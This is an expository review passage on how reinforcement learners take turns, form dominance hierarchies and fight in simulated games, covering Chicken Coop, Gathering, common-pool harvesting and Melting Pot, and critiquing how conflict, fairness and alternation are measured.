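In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated learners whose strategies depend on what both players did in the previous round. A selfish learner tries a slightly altered strategy and keeps it if its own payoff would rise. A fairness-minded learner usually keeps changes that raise the pair's total payoff when the two players' payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when the payoffs are far apart.

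In both Hawk-Dove games, which McAvoy and colleagues call snowdrift, and the "hero game", two selfish learners often ended up with one always insisting and the other always yielding. The Battle of the Exes fits their definition of the hero game, because when both players go to the better shop, one of them can make both better off by leaving, and the one who stays benefits more. If at least one learner was fairness-minded, the pair reliably learned to alternate in the hero game. In Hawk-Dove games, such pairs most often did so if alternating gave higher payoffs than both yielding every time.

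McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with those that earned more becoming more common. Given enough time to learn, fairness-minded learners replaced selfish ones in the prisoner's dilemma, where selfish pairs often ended up with low payoffs. In the hero game, selfish learning could persist. A selfish learner there earns more than its partner in some pairs and less in others, but its average payoff is as high as it would be with turn-taking, so selection on average payoffs can't remove this inequality.

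The learners in these simulations can calculate what a changed strategy would earn against their partner's current one. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to find this out by trying strategies that may lower its payoff, so the simulated learners' success doesn't show that two Q-learners would learn to alternate as easily.

### Learners that try to steer each other

A learner can also try to influence what its partner learns. In 2001, the computer scientists Michael Littman and Peter Stone described a strategy called "Bully", which always plays the action that gives it the highest reward when its partner makes its own best reply. In the Battle of the Exes, Bully always goes to the better shop. A follower, which learns which action gives it the highest reward, goes to the other shop, so Bully gets 2 every round and the follower gets 1. Two Bullies collide every round and get 0 each, or lose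 1 unit each in the Hawk-Dove example.

Bully also depends on the follower caring only about its own payoff, and people don't always behave that way. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a program. One version of the program was generous, and another was extortionate, so that cooperation earned the program far more than it earned the person. Against either, people would have earned the most by cooperating every time. They cooperated in about 31% of rounds at the start, and by the end in 85% against the generous program but only 33% against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer.

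Later researchers developed opponent shaping, in which a learner predicts how its behaviour will affect the partner's next learning step. McAvoy and colleagues note that the method requires a lot of information about the partner. It can also fail if both learners use it. In 2019, Letcher and colleagues showed that such learners can be what they called "arrogant", with each relying on the other to adapt.

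The Hawk-Dove example shows how this could happen. Suppose both learners play hawk every time, and each assumes the other is an ordinary learner that is about to back down a little. A learner that keeps playing hawk predicts that its partner will play hawk 90% of the time, for an average payoff of −0.5. If it eases off to 90% itself, yielding becomes less attractive to the partner, so it predicts that the partner will drop only to 93%, for an average of −0.57. Neither learner therefore eases off, and both keep losing 1 unit per contest. Yielding completely would bring 0, but a learner that considers only small changes doesn't evaluate that option. Letcher and colleagues proposed a method that reduces the shaping when it would stop the learners from settling.

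### Why equal totals don't prove turn-taking

Suppose players A and B play ten rounds of the Battle of the Exes without colliding. The table shows who got the better reward in each round. In three of the four sequences, both players earn 15 units and the pair has perfect efficiency and fairness, but only one of the three is strict turn-taking.

| Better reward went to | Total for A and B | CALT | AALT |
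|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B A B | 15, 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A B B A A B B A A B | 15, 15 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| A A A A A B B B B B | 15, 15 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| A A A A A A A A A A | 20, 10 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The last two columns show alternation metrics from Papadopoulos and colleagues. For n agents, each metric scores every run of n consecutive rounds and averages the scores. Perfect alternation, in which every agent wins exactly once in each run, scores 1. With two players and ten rounds, there are nine overlapping runs. In the third sequence, A wins the first five rounds and B wins the last five, so only the middle run contains a win for each player, and the sequence's CALT score is barely higher than that of permanent dominance.

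In these metrics, agents that reach the prize together each count as one arrival. There are six metrics, of which CALT, EALT and AALT are the primary ones. These three and the simpler FALT score a run as follows:

| Metric | Score for a run of n rounds |
|---|---|
| FALT | Number of different agents that reached the prize, divided by total arrivals |
| CALT | FALT squared, reduced further when agents arrive together |
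| EALT | Share of rounds with a sole winner, multiplied by the share of agents that reached the prize |
| AALT | Number of agents with exactly one sole win, divided by total arrivals |

The two remaining metrics, qFALT and qEALT, are the squares of a run's FALT and EALT scores. Papadopoulos and colleagues treat CALT as the main measure and recommend reporting it alongside efficiency and fairness. Because CALT scores are hard to interpret on their own, the researchers also convert each score into an equivalent number of perfectly alternating agents, n × √CALT. Permanent dominance in a pair, for example, is equivalent to one such agent.

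### Q-learners compared with chance

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested groups of two to ten Q-learners in the Honey-Jar Game. Each agent starts two steps from a prize and repeatedly chooses to move or stay. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. Agents left behind get nothing, whereas in the Battle of the Exes an agent that yields still gets a smaller reward.

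For comparison, the researchers also had agents choose at random for 10,000 games. Two random agents had an efficiency of 0.82 and a fairness of 0.97, scores that could easily be mistaken for successful coordination. The table gives the CALT results for Q-learners that could see every agent's position and remember which agent won the previous game.

| Agents | Q-learners | Random agents | Q-learners' equivalent in perfectly alternating agents |
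|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.2 |

The Q-learners scored below chance on alternation in every group. With three agents, their fairness in sole wins was 0.99, so the usual measure would not have revealed the failure. During training, their alternation scores first rose, then fell below the random level as they explored less. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several causes, including that an agent that gives way is rewarded only several games later and that its partners' behaviour keeps changing while it learns.

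They also say that the learners concentrated access to the prize more than chance would. Collisions must also be part of the explanation, because the learners' EALT was only 0.20, and it would have been 0.33 if one of three agents had won every game alone. Such collisions are hard to escape because an agent that holds back when all the others go for the prize still gets nothing.

In another version, the agents saw only positions and had no memory of earlier games. Every game starts from the same positions, so once the agents' choices have settled, the same agents arrive first every time. They then can't take turns, although Papadopoulos and colleagues state that these agents could also represent a rotation. The highest possible CALT score is then 1/n² for n agents, which is 0.25 for two and 0.01 for ten, both well below chance. The researchers' one test of a neural network used this version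 with three agents, so the network's score of 0.13 doesn't show that neural networks can't learn to take turns.

The agents with memory could have learned to take turns, since knowing who won last is enough to tell whose turn comes next. Their failure to do so is better evidence, but it comes from one game and one set of learning parameters, and the pairs trained for only 1,000 games. The Q-learners that reliably took turns in the Battle of the Exes, where yielding still earned them something, needed more than 100 times as many rounds.

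## The Chicken Coop experiment: ranks among reinforcement learners

Pairs of learners often settle into a fixed rank. Rachum and colleagues used a game they call Chicken Coop to test whether a larger group of independent learners can form a whole hierarchy.

In *How Is an Agent Like a Wolf?* (2000), Tomlinson, Blumberg and Rhodes had already suggested giving software agents ranks. Programs compete for limited resources such as computing power and access to files, and rank could shorten their negotiations, much as it spares wolves a fight over every carcass. It could also help agents form alliances and make a system easier for people to understand. To take part in a hierarchy, they thought, an agent needed a record of its relationships, a way to communicate about them, and a goal to compete for. Tomlinson later worked on Chicken Coop, whose agents have no signals and learn about rank only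 from the results of their contests.

One of the examples from 2000 shows how strict rank can be inefficient. Program A has a priority of 0.9 for some files, B has 0.8 and C has 0.7. B and C can use the files at the same time, but neither can share them with A, so more work might get done if B and C went first. Chicken Coop leaves out such alliances because every contest is between two agents.

### The game and its measures

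Six agents play. In each episode, the program divides them into three random pairs, and each pair plays a single round of Chicken. An agent observes only a number that identifies its opponent. It then chooses hawk or dove and receives one of these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Agent plays dove | −2 | 0 |

An agent that yields to a hawk loses 2 units here, whereas in the Hawk-Dove example it loses nothing. Two doves get nothing instead of splitting a prize. The agents can't take turns because they don't observe who won last time.

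Aggressiveness is the share of rounds in which an agent plays hawk. Rachum and colleagues define two agents' rapport as the absolute difference between their aggressiveness towards each other. The threshold for a dominance relationship is a rapport of 0.55.

Rapport is zero both for two agents that always fight and for two that always yield, so despite its name, it doesn't measure how peaceful a pair is. A pair can pass the threshold while fighting often. If one agent always plays hawk and the other does so 40% of the time, their rapport is 0.6, but they fight in 40% of their meetings and together lose an average of 6.2 units per round.

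### How the agents learn

Rachum and colleagues trained each agent's neural network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They call each batch of 512 episodes a generation, and any two agents meet about 102 times in one. After each generation, PPO raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It also discourages large changes in a single update. With the setting used here, the training objective doesn't improve further once an action's probability has risen by about 30%, for example from 50% to 65%.

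With these payoffs, hawk and dove earn the same on average when the partner plays hawk 5/13 of the time, or about 38%. (Rachum and colleagues' paper does not include this calculation or the others below that use the payoffs.) Two untrained agents that both play hawk half the time will therefore play it less often at first. Once chance leaves one of them above 38% and the other below, the gap tends to widen, as in the Hawk-Dove example.

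### Three hundred populations, 248 hierarchies

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations, each in isolation, and report that every one converged to a dominance hierarchy. The agents' overall aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced levels, since an agent that dominates three of its five opponents plays hawk in about three fifths of its rounds. Which agent ended up at which rank differed from one population to the next.

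The 300 populations formed 248 distinct hierarchies. Most appeared only once, and none appeared more than three times. This is about what one would expect if every linear order were equally likely. If 17 populations had cycles and the other 283 each drew one of the 720 possible linear orders at random, those 283 would produce about 234 different orders. The actual number was 231. So an agent's number gave it no noticeable advantage.

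Only 17 of the 248 distinct hierarchies contained a cycle. No hierarchy appeared in more than three populations, so between 17 and 51 of the 300 populations had a cycle, and between 83% and 94% were linear. Coin tosses would have produced a linear order in only 2.2% of populations, or six or seven of the 300.

### Why there are so few cycles

The payoffs give the agents no reason to avoid cycles. A pair with settled roles earns a total of 3 units per round, whichever agent is dominant, so a group with cycles earns as much as one with a linear hierarchy. In one population that Rachum and colleagues describe, agent 4 dominated everyone, agents 0 and 2 were at the bottom, and agents 1, 3 and 5 formed a cycle. Each of those three would average 2.2 units per round, and in a linear order they would average 3.6, 2.2 and 0.8, which is the same total.

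Strength can't explain the linear orders either, because the agents have no such attribute. If each agent had learned about each opponent separately, the fifteen relationships would have been independent, like coin tosses. Something must therefore carry over from one opponent to another. The most likely source is the network, since each agent uses the same one for all five opponents. An update that makes an agent more hawkish towards one opponent can make it more hawkish towards the rest, which is in effect a winner effect that nobody programmed. Random differences between the untrained networks could have the same effect, by making some agents more hawkish towards every opponent from the start.

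The carry-over would have to be strong. Suppose that the more hawkish agent in each pair becomes dominant, and that half the variation in hawkishness is general and half is specific to the partner. If both parts follow a normal distribution, about 13% of trios form a cycle. A group of six contains 20 trios, so it would have two or three cycles on average. For most groups to have none, nearly all of the variation that decides the roles would have to be general. Giving each agent a separate network for each opponent would test this explanation. If it is right, linear orders should become almost as rare as they would be if coin tosses decided each pair's roles.

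*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) offers a more general reason to expect few cycles. When one competitor's advantage over another depends smoothly on their traits, cycles become rarer as the competitors become more alike. This is because small advantages roughly add up. If A is slightly ahead of B, and B is slightly ahead of C, then A is ahead of C by about the sum of the two leads. Chicken Coop agents are probably most alike early in training, when a small lead can decide a pair's roles. They end up very different, though, so it is unclear how much of the theory applies to them.

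### Who gains from the order

In a linear hierarchy with settled roles, an agent earns 5 units from each opponent it dominates and −2 from each opponent that dominates it. The table compares its average with the average of −0.77 in the mixed equilibrium, where every agent plays hawk 5/13 of the time.

| Rank | Opponents dominated | Average payoff per round | Gain over the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
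| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.77 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.37 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.97 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.0 | −1.23 |

The group gains a great deal from the hierarchy, an average of 1.5 units per agent. But the hierarchy leaves the lowest agent worse off, and the one above it barely gains. Both would do better to stay out of the game for a payoff of zero, but Chicken Coop doesn't offer that option. An agent with an equal chance of each rank would still prefer the hierarchy to the mixture.

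The lowest agent keeps yielding because playing hawk against a committed hawk brings −10 instead of −2. Rachum and colleagues describe this as enforcement, with every agent above the bottom punishing those below it that refuse to yield. A fight lowers the dominant agent's reward by 15, from 5 to −10, but the rebel's by only 8. The dominant agent has learned to play hawk against that opponent, and it keeps doing so until enough fights have changed its network. Nothing in the game requires it to judge that obedience is worth the loss.

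The payoffs also favour rank by design. A pair in opposite roles earns 3 units in total, while two doves earn nothing, so peaceful sharing isn't an alternative. The game would still be Chicken if two doves each got 2 units instead of 0, and a pair that always yielded would then earn 4 units, more than a ranked pair. A hierarchy would still be stable, because each dove could get 5 by switching to hawk. Agents might therefore form ranks that left the group worse off than sharing would. Rachum and colleagues used only one set of payoffs, so their experiment can't show whether agents form hierarchies when sharing would earn them more.

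A convention that works well inside one population can do harm outside it. Suppose agents from two separately trained populations meet, and each treats a stranger as it would treat the member of its own population with the same number. Averaged over all ranks, agents play hawk half the time. If the two populations' conventions are independent, the agents fight in a quarter of their meetings, both yield in another quarter, and average −1.75 units each. This is worse than both the 1.5 they average within their own population and the −0.77 that agents with no convention average.

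### Recognising the opponent

To test whether ranks depend on recognition, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten populations at each level of accuracy from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The more reliably the agents could identify their opponents, the higher their rapport. Since the researchers set the accuracy themselves, this is good evidence that recognition causes dominance relationships to form. They show the result in a graph but don't state the size of the effect.

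Rapport can stay above zero even when recognition fails completely, because agents can still specialise. With these payoffs, six agents that can't tell one another apart have an equilibrium in which two always play hawk and four always play dove. Eight of the fifteen pairs then have a rapport of 1. But the two hawks fight whenever they meet, and the doves get nothing from one another, so the agents average only 0.13 units each. They need recognition to go from two types to a full order in which every pair has settled roles.

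In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the agents' identifiers made their behaviour fully symmetric, so they had no basis for taking different roles. Chicken Coop agents can still diverge without identifiers because they have separate networks. *Beyond Training Time, Test-Time Coordination is Essential for Cooperative MARL* (2026) analyses a team of identical agents that cannot tell themselves apart. In the only symmetric equilibrium they choose at random, and the probability of a collision approaches about 63% as the team grows. Fixed identities solve this problem by letting the agents learn a convention, but they aren't enough when the best assignment of roles keeps changing with facts that no single agent can see. A Chicken Coop hierarchy would have the same weakness if, for example, the contested item were sometimes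 far more useful to a low-ranking agent.

### Passing the order on to newcomers

Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could outlast the agents that formed it. From each of ten trained populations, they moved up to four agents, the veterans, into a new group, filled the other places with untrained agents, and trained the newcomers. They did this 30 times per population for each number of veterans. Each newcomer took over the identifying number of an agent that had left, so the veterans treated it as they had treated that agent.

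Transmission fidelity, the measure of success, is the share of relationships between newcomers that run in the same direction as in the old group. A coin toss for each pair would give 50% on average. With two veterans and four newcomers, the median was 80%. Four newcomers form six pairs, so each group's score is a multiple of one sixth, and the 80% is presumably a rounded five sixths. If the newcomers had formed a linear order at random, only 17% of groups would have scored that high.

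Veterans can indirectly teach two newcomers how to treat each other, even though they take no part in the newcomers' meetings. Suppose the old order, from top to bottom, was A, B, C, D, E, F, and only B and E remain. Both yield to the newcomer in A's place, which learns to insist. Both insist against the newcomer in F's place, which learns to yield. The newcomers in the places of C and D each meet one veteran that insists and one that yields. If newcomers carry over what they learned from the veterans to their meetings with each other, A's successor will come to dominate the other three, and F's will end up at the bottom. Chance decides only the relationship between C's and D's successors.

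This simple account fits the reported figure well. If newcomers always reproduce the old relationship when a veteran ranks between them, and otherwise form an order at random, then two veterans in random places give a median score of five sixths and an average of 75%. With K veterans, the average is (K + 1)/(K + 2), which rises from 50% with none to 83% with four. The account also predicts that newcomers without a veteran between them should match the old order only about half the time, which would be easy to check. If so, the veterans pass on rough positions in the order and nothing about particular pairs.

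Rachum and colleagues describe training only the newcomers at this stage. If the veterans' networks stayed fixed, no rebellion could have succeeded, so the old order could survive more easily than in a group where everyone keeps learning. Tomlinson and colleagues recommended a period in which others tolerate new agents' mistakes, as adult wolves tolerate pups. The newcomers here had no such period, and one that played hawk against a higher-ranked veteran immediately lost 10 units.

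The researchers suggest that newcomers could become the veterans of a third group, and so on indefinitely, so that the hierarchy would no longer depend on any particular agents. They didn't test this, and small errors would add up. Later groups would still have a hierarchy, but eventually one very different from the original. Suppose that in each transfer two randomly chosen agents stay and four new ones join, that relationships involving a veteran always survive, and that the others survive 80% of the time. About 71% of the relationships would then match the original after five transfers, and about 59% after ten.

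### The comparison with hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compared their results with two sets of animal records, mainly by putting the graphs side by side. One set covers the 14 groups of four hens, where about half the groups had a cycle at some point. Individual hens and agents tended to keep the same level of aggressiveness, whatever their rank. But the agents' graph leaves out every population with a cycle. In the remaining populations, the even steps between ranks follow almost automatically from the definition of aggressiveness.

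The mouse records come from 20 groups of 12 males, observed for 22 days. The researchers measured how often a single individual held each rank, rather than several tied in a cycle. In both the mice and 30 populations of 12 agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. The researchers chose the agents' learning rate, 15 times the rate in the main experiment, to match the mouse data as closely as possible, so the frequency of cycles is not independent evidence that the agents resemble the mice.

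The shape of the pattern is also weak evidence, because almost any nearly linear order would have it. The smallest cycle takes up three neighbouring ranks. Among 12 ranks, the top rank belongs to only one of the ten such trios, while a rank in the middle belongs to three. If cycles appeared in random places, a middle rank would therefore be about three times as likely as the top rank to be involved.

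In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, an agent would settle at one rank for some generations and then move to another. Rachum and colleagues liken this to rank changes in animals, but the causes are probably different. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, challenges among wolves are most common when a young animal approaches adulthood or when age or injury weakens a dominant one. Chicken Coop agents don't age or get hurt. A subordinate does best to yield as long as its partner plays hawk more than 38% of the time, so small fluctuations can't reverse a settled pair, though a large enough update to either network can.

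### Replications and related results

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the experiment, although one would be fairly easy to do. The researchers' code, *Chicken Coop*, is public and includes a command for each of the main experiments. Rachum and colleagues used only PPO, to avoid mixing up the effects of different learning methods, so a replication with other algorithms would be the most useful. The Q-learners in the Honey-Jar Game kept colliding in a task where yielding earned nothing, so it isn't safe to assume that every learner would settle into ranks.

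The closest independent result used a different algorithm, but with only two agents. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, placed two agents on the edges of a 64-by-64 grid. Each had to reach the opposite side, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for every step. The agents were deep Q-learners, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Although their starting positions were symmetric, one learned to go straight across while the other learned to step aside or wait. The agent that happened to reach its goal first in training became the one that went straight.

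This supports the idea that an early accident can decide a pair's roles, in a task where agents have to learn for themselves how to insist and how to yield. However, the paper is short, and the two researchers don't report how many times they repeated the training. With only one pair, the experiment also can't show whether agents would form a linear order.

In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) asks when lasting roles can form in a large population whose members rarely meet the same partner twice. In his mathematical model, two agents each choose to go or defer. If both go, each gets −1, and if both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Each agent has a status that reflects its past actions and that others can read only imperfectly. An agent goes if its status seems higher than its partner's and defers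 if it seems lower. Going then raises its status, and deferring lowers it.

Roles emerge only if this feedback is strong enough. Puelma Touzel measures its strength by multiplying four factors, including how long a status lasts and how accurately others can read it. If the product is below one, chance differences in status fade. If it is above one, they grow until the population splits into agents that usually go and agents that usually defer. Agents that follow the roles get 4 units on average, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium. An agent that always had to defer would get only 2, so the lowest-ranked agents would be better off without the hierarchy, as in Chicken Coop.

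If status is visible, agents don't need to remember individuals, so such an order could extend to strangers. But the model assumes that agents follow the status signal, whereas Chicken Coop agents had to learn how to respond to each number. In the model, as in Chicken Coop, a pair earns more by taking opposite roles than by both yielding (8 units instead of 6).

Rachum and colleagues proposed several extensions, such as attaching drawbacks to high rank, letting agents belong to several hierarchies at once, and giving them a shared goal alongside their rivalry. They also wondered whether agents that use opponent shaping would try to gain rank by influencing how others learn. The team also suggested studying hierarchies among language models. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) has since done so and found that hierarchies form only under specific conditions.

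### The cost of forming the ranks

Rachum and colleagues don't report the total reward that agents lose during training before their roles are settled, but the payoffs give a rough idea of the scale. If untrained agents play hawk half the time, they average −1.75 units per round, which is 3.25 less than agents in a settled hierarchy. For six agents over 512 episodes, this difference adds up to about 10,000 units per generation. Agents that have reached the mixed equilibrium but haven't yet taken opposite roles still lose about 7,000 units per generation.

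The total therefore depends on how many generations the agents spend in this phase, which the learning rate probably affects. Faster learners should settle into their roles sooner, but the preliminary experiments suggest they are also more likely to lose them again. The best rate for the group would balance the losses from settling slowly against those from repeatedly losing roles. To find it, the researchers would need to add up the rewards over all of training, as well as record which hierarchy the agents ended up with.

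## Simulated worlds: how conflict and its costs are measured

In Chicken Coop, agents choose between hawk and dove, so the record of their choices shows how aggressive they are. In a simulated world with space and time, an agent turns, steps forward or fires a beam, and no single action is "hawk". An agent walking towards an apple may be challenging a rival or may not have seen the rival. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperation is a property of an agent's policy, its overall way of choosing actions. Researchers therefore have to decide which behaviour to count as conflict, and their choice can affect whether a group looks peaceful or violent.

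### Gathering: counting shots

In Leibo and colleagues' Gathering game, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. Each apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a fixed time-out. This attack, known as zapping or tagging, earns no points, so an agent can gain from it only by collecting apples while its rival is away.

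Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by counting how often an agent fired and dividing by the number of steps in which both agents were in play. An agent that fires 40 times in 1,000 steps has a rate of 0.04 if both agents are always present, and 0.08 if both are present only half the time. Dividing by all steps would make successful attackers seem less aggressive than they are, because they spend much of the game with nobody to shoot at.

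Leibo and colleagues trained deep Q-learners in Gathering for 40 million steps, varying the apple supply and the length of time-outs. The agents fired more when apples were scarce and when time-outs were long. The researchers treat the length of the time-out as the cost of conflict, but a longer time-out harms the victim and gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. In the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, either hawk may bear the cost of a fight, so a higher cost makes hawk rarer.

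Suppose one apple appears every five steps and the agents normally share them equally. A 25-step time-out lets the attacker collect five apples instead of 2.5, and a 100-step time-out lets it collect 20 instead of 10. The pair's total falls only by any apples left uncollected while the attacker aims. If apples are instead so plentiful that each agent can collect one every two steps, whatever the other does, a 25-step time-out reduces the pair's total by 12.5 apples and the attacker gains nothing. Agents therefore have the most reason to attack when each removal reduces the group's total the least, so the rate of fire is a poor measure of how much conflict harms the group.

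A low rate of fire in Gathering may mean only that the agents can't aim, so it is also a poor guide to how peaceful more capable agents would be. Agents with larger neural networks fired more in the game. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, two agents earn more by catching prey together. Cooperation is the harder skill in that game, and larger networks made agents more cooperative.

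Two other settings affected how often agents fired. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, since the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less. Leibo and colleagues think the extra experience helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim.

### Turning policies into a payoff table

To connect Gathering to game theory, the researchers sorted trained policies into peaceful ones, taken from worlds with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and aggressive ones, taken from worlds with scarce apples and long time-outs. They repeatedly sampled two policies, had them play one episode against each other, and entered the rewards in a two-by-two table until the averages settled. They made a separate table for each combination of apple supply and time-out length.

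When a table showed a social dilemma, in which individual and group interests conflict, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma rather than Hawk-Dove. Against an aggressive opponent, an aggressive agent did better than a peaceful one. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an attacker had none. If these were the only two policies available, a fixed rank wouldn't last, because the subordinate would gain by shooting back.

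But the result depends on which policies the researchers included in the table. The peaceful agents had learned in worlds where they had little need to avoid other agents. An agent that had learned to stay out of range and collect whatever its rival left might do better against an attacker than one that shoots back. If the table included that policy, the game could be Hawk-Dove again.

### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

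In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a larger group of agents that can destroy their shared resource by harvesting too much. An apple has a 10% chance of growing back at each step if at least five other apples remain within two squares, 5% if three or four remain, and 1% if one or two remain. If none remain, it doesn't grow back until the next episode. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit doesn't directly change either agent's score.

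Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number could describe such a group, so they proposed four measures and averaged the results over episodes. In the table, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps and Rᵢ is agent i's total reward.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | U = ΣRᵢ / T | The group's reward per step |
| Equality | E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ\|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2N × ΣRᵢ) | How evenly the agents share the reward |
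| Sustainability | S = Σtᵢ / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects a reward | How late in the episode the agents are still collecting |
| Peace | P = (N × T − total steps agents spend removed) / T | The average number of agents in play |

Suppose four agents collect 40, 30, 20 and 10 apples in 1,000 steps. Efficiency is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The differences between pairs of agents add up to 100, and the formula counts each pair twice, so equality is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. If one agent collected all 100 apples, equality would be 0.25, the lowest possible score for four agents when no reward is negative. Sustainability is about 500 if the agents collect at a steady rate throughout, and about 100 if they collect steadily but run out of apples at step 200.

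Suppose these four agents are removed ten times in total, for 25 steps each time. They lose 250 of their 4,000 agent-steps, so peace is 3,750/1,000 = 3.75 out of a possible 4. The score would be the same if one agent suffered all ten removals, or if there were five removals of 50 steps. The time agents spend chasing or hiding from one another doesn't affect the score, and missed shots affect it only if they lead to a removal.

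The score also doesn't measure how many apples the group lost. Suppose each agent would have collected one apple every ten steps. Over the 250 missing agent-steps, the group lost 25 apples if nobody else took the missing agents' share, and none if the others collected everything anyway. In Perolat and colleagues' world, the group could even collect more apples because agents were missing.

### When removing agents protects the apples

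The groups went through three phases during training. For about the first 900 episodes, agents learned to find apples but found no benefit in tagging, so peace rose. They then became so good at harvesting that, at the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through the episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce and take the apples those rivals would have eaten. They gradually began to tag when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their original levels. Because some agents were always in time-out, fewer were harvesting, so the apples had time to grow back.

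Perolat and colleagues tested this explanation by training agents in the same world with tagging disabled. These agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode, and their final sustainability was considerably lower. Their peace score was perfect because no agent could remove another. More conflict, as measured by the peace score, can therefore accompany a higher total reward. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes excessive tagging in the same game as lowering long-term productivity. Both can be true if some tagging helps the group but too much harms it.

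Perolat and colleagues found evidence that agents had an incentive to fight more than was good for the group. They mixed policies that tag with policies that don't in different proportions and calculated the average reward for each mixture. Late in training, an agent did better by tagging whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The group as a whole did best when seven agents did not tag and the rest did, so a complete ban on tagging would not have been best for the group either.

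Tagging also allowed agents to hold territory. When only one of twelve agents could tag, it drove the others out of one part of the map, harvested sustainably there and earned more than they did. The other eleven generally exhausted the area left to them. This resembles the ownership rule in contests between animals, but the intruders here couldn't tag back, so the experiment doesn't show that equally armed agents would respect owners.

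In further experiments, all the agents could tag, and walls divided the map into regions. If each region had only one entrance, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded when the regions were equally productive, but persisted when one was richer than the others. On maps with more entrances or no inner walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage. The equality measure reflects uneven rewards within an episode, but the researchers had to follow individual agents over time to find out whether the same one was always ahead.

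### Territory: attacks that destroy the resource

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a large collection of test worlds, including the Territory games, in which conflict can do permanent damage. Agents claim walls by painting them in their own colour. Starting 25 steps after it is painted, each wall gives its owner a reward at random, on average once every 100 steps. Two zaps destroy a wall permanently. Two zaps also remove an agent for the rest of the game, and its walls become unclaimed.

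The three versions differ in how easily agents can divide the world. In Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms, which offer an obvious division. An agent can break through a wall to invade its neighbour, but the wall is then lost to everyone. If the neighbour abandons its room, other agents have a reason to invade it too and leave their own rooms undefended, so one attack can set off a chain of attacks. In Open, nine agents start close together, some distance from the walls. In Inside Out, five agents start around the edge of a maze that changes every episode, so they have to settle new borders each time.

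The peace score would capture only part of the damage. If an agent is permanently removed at step 100 of a 1,000-step game with nine agents, peace falls from 9 to 8.1, compared with 8.975 for a single 25-step removal. But destroying a wall doesn't change the score, even though a wall destroyed with 800 steps left would have rewarded its owner about eight more times. Agents can also provoke one another without zapping, by throwing paint through a wall two squares thick and claiming the far side, which Agapiou and colleagues describe as somewhat aggressive.

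The standard Melting Pot score is the average reward of the agents under test, the "focal" agents, when they meet unfamiliar agents that the researchers trained separately. It reflects conflict only through its effect on that reward, so it includes what the focal agents lose by fighting but not what they make the others lose. Suppose a focal agent joins four others and all five would normally earn 20. If it attacks and earns 30 while the others drop to 10 each, its score rises by half, although the group's total falls from 100 to 70. Agapiou and colleagues suggest reporting the other agents' average reward as a secondary measure, which would show their losses.

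A high score can come from aggression in some tests and from resisting it in another. In one test, a focal agent meets eight agents that do nothing, and the designers note that it would be rational to eliminate them all and claim every wall. In another, the researchers add one very aggressive agent to a group of focal agents, which have to defend themselves or flee.

To compare results between worlds, Agapiou and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. These limits indicate little about how peaceful the agents are. The best agent is usually one trained specifically for that test, and the worst usually acts at random. But in one test in the Territory world Inside Out, the specially trained agent did no better than the random one, and in two other Territory tests, the random agent beat some of the trained ones.

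Inside Out allows a useful comparison that the standard score does not make explicit. In one test, four focal agents share the maze with an aggressive visitor, and in another, with a visitor that claims a moderate area and mostly tolerates its neighbours. The difference in the focal agents' unscaled rewards between the two tests would indicate how much reward they lose to an aggressive neighbour, although part of it could come from how much land each visitor takes rather than from the fighting.

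### Attacks that cost points

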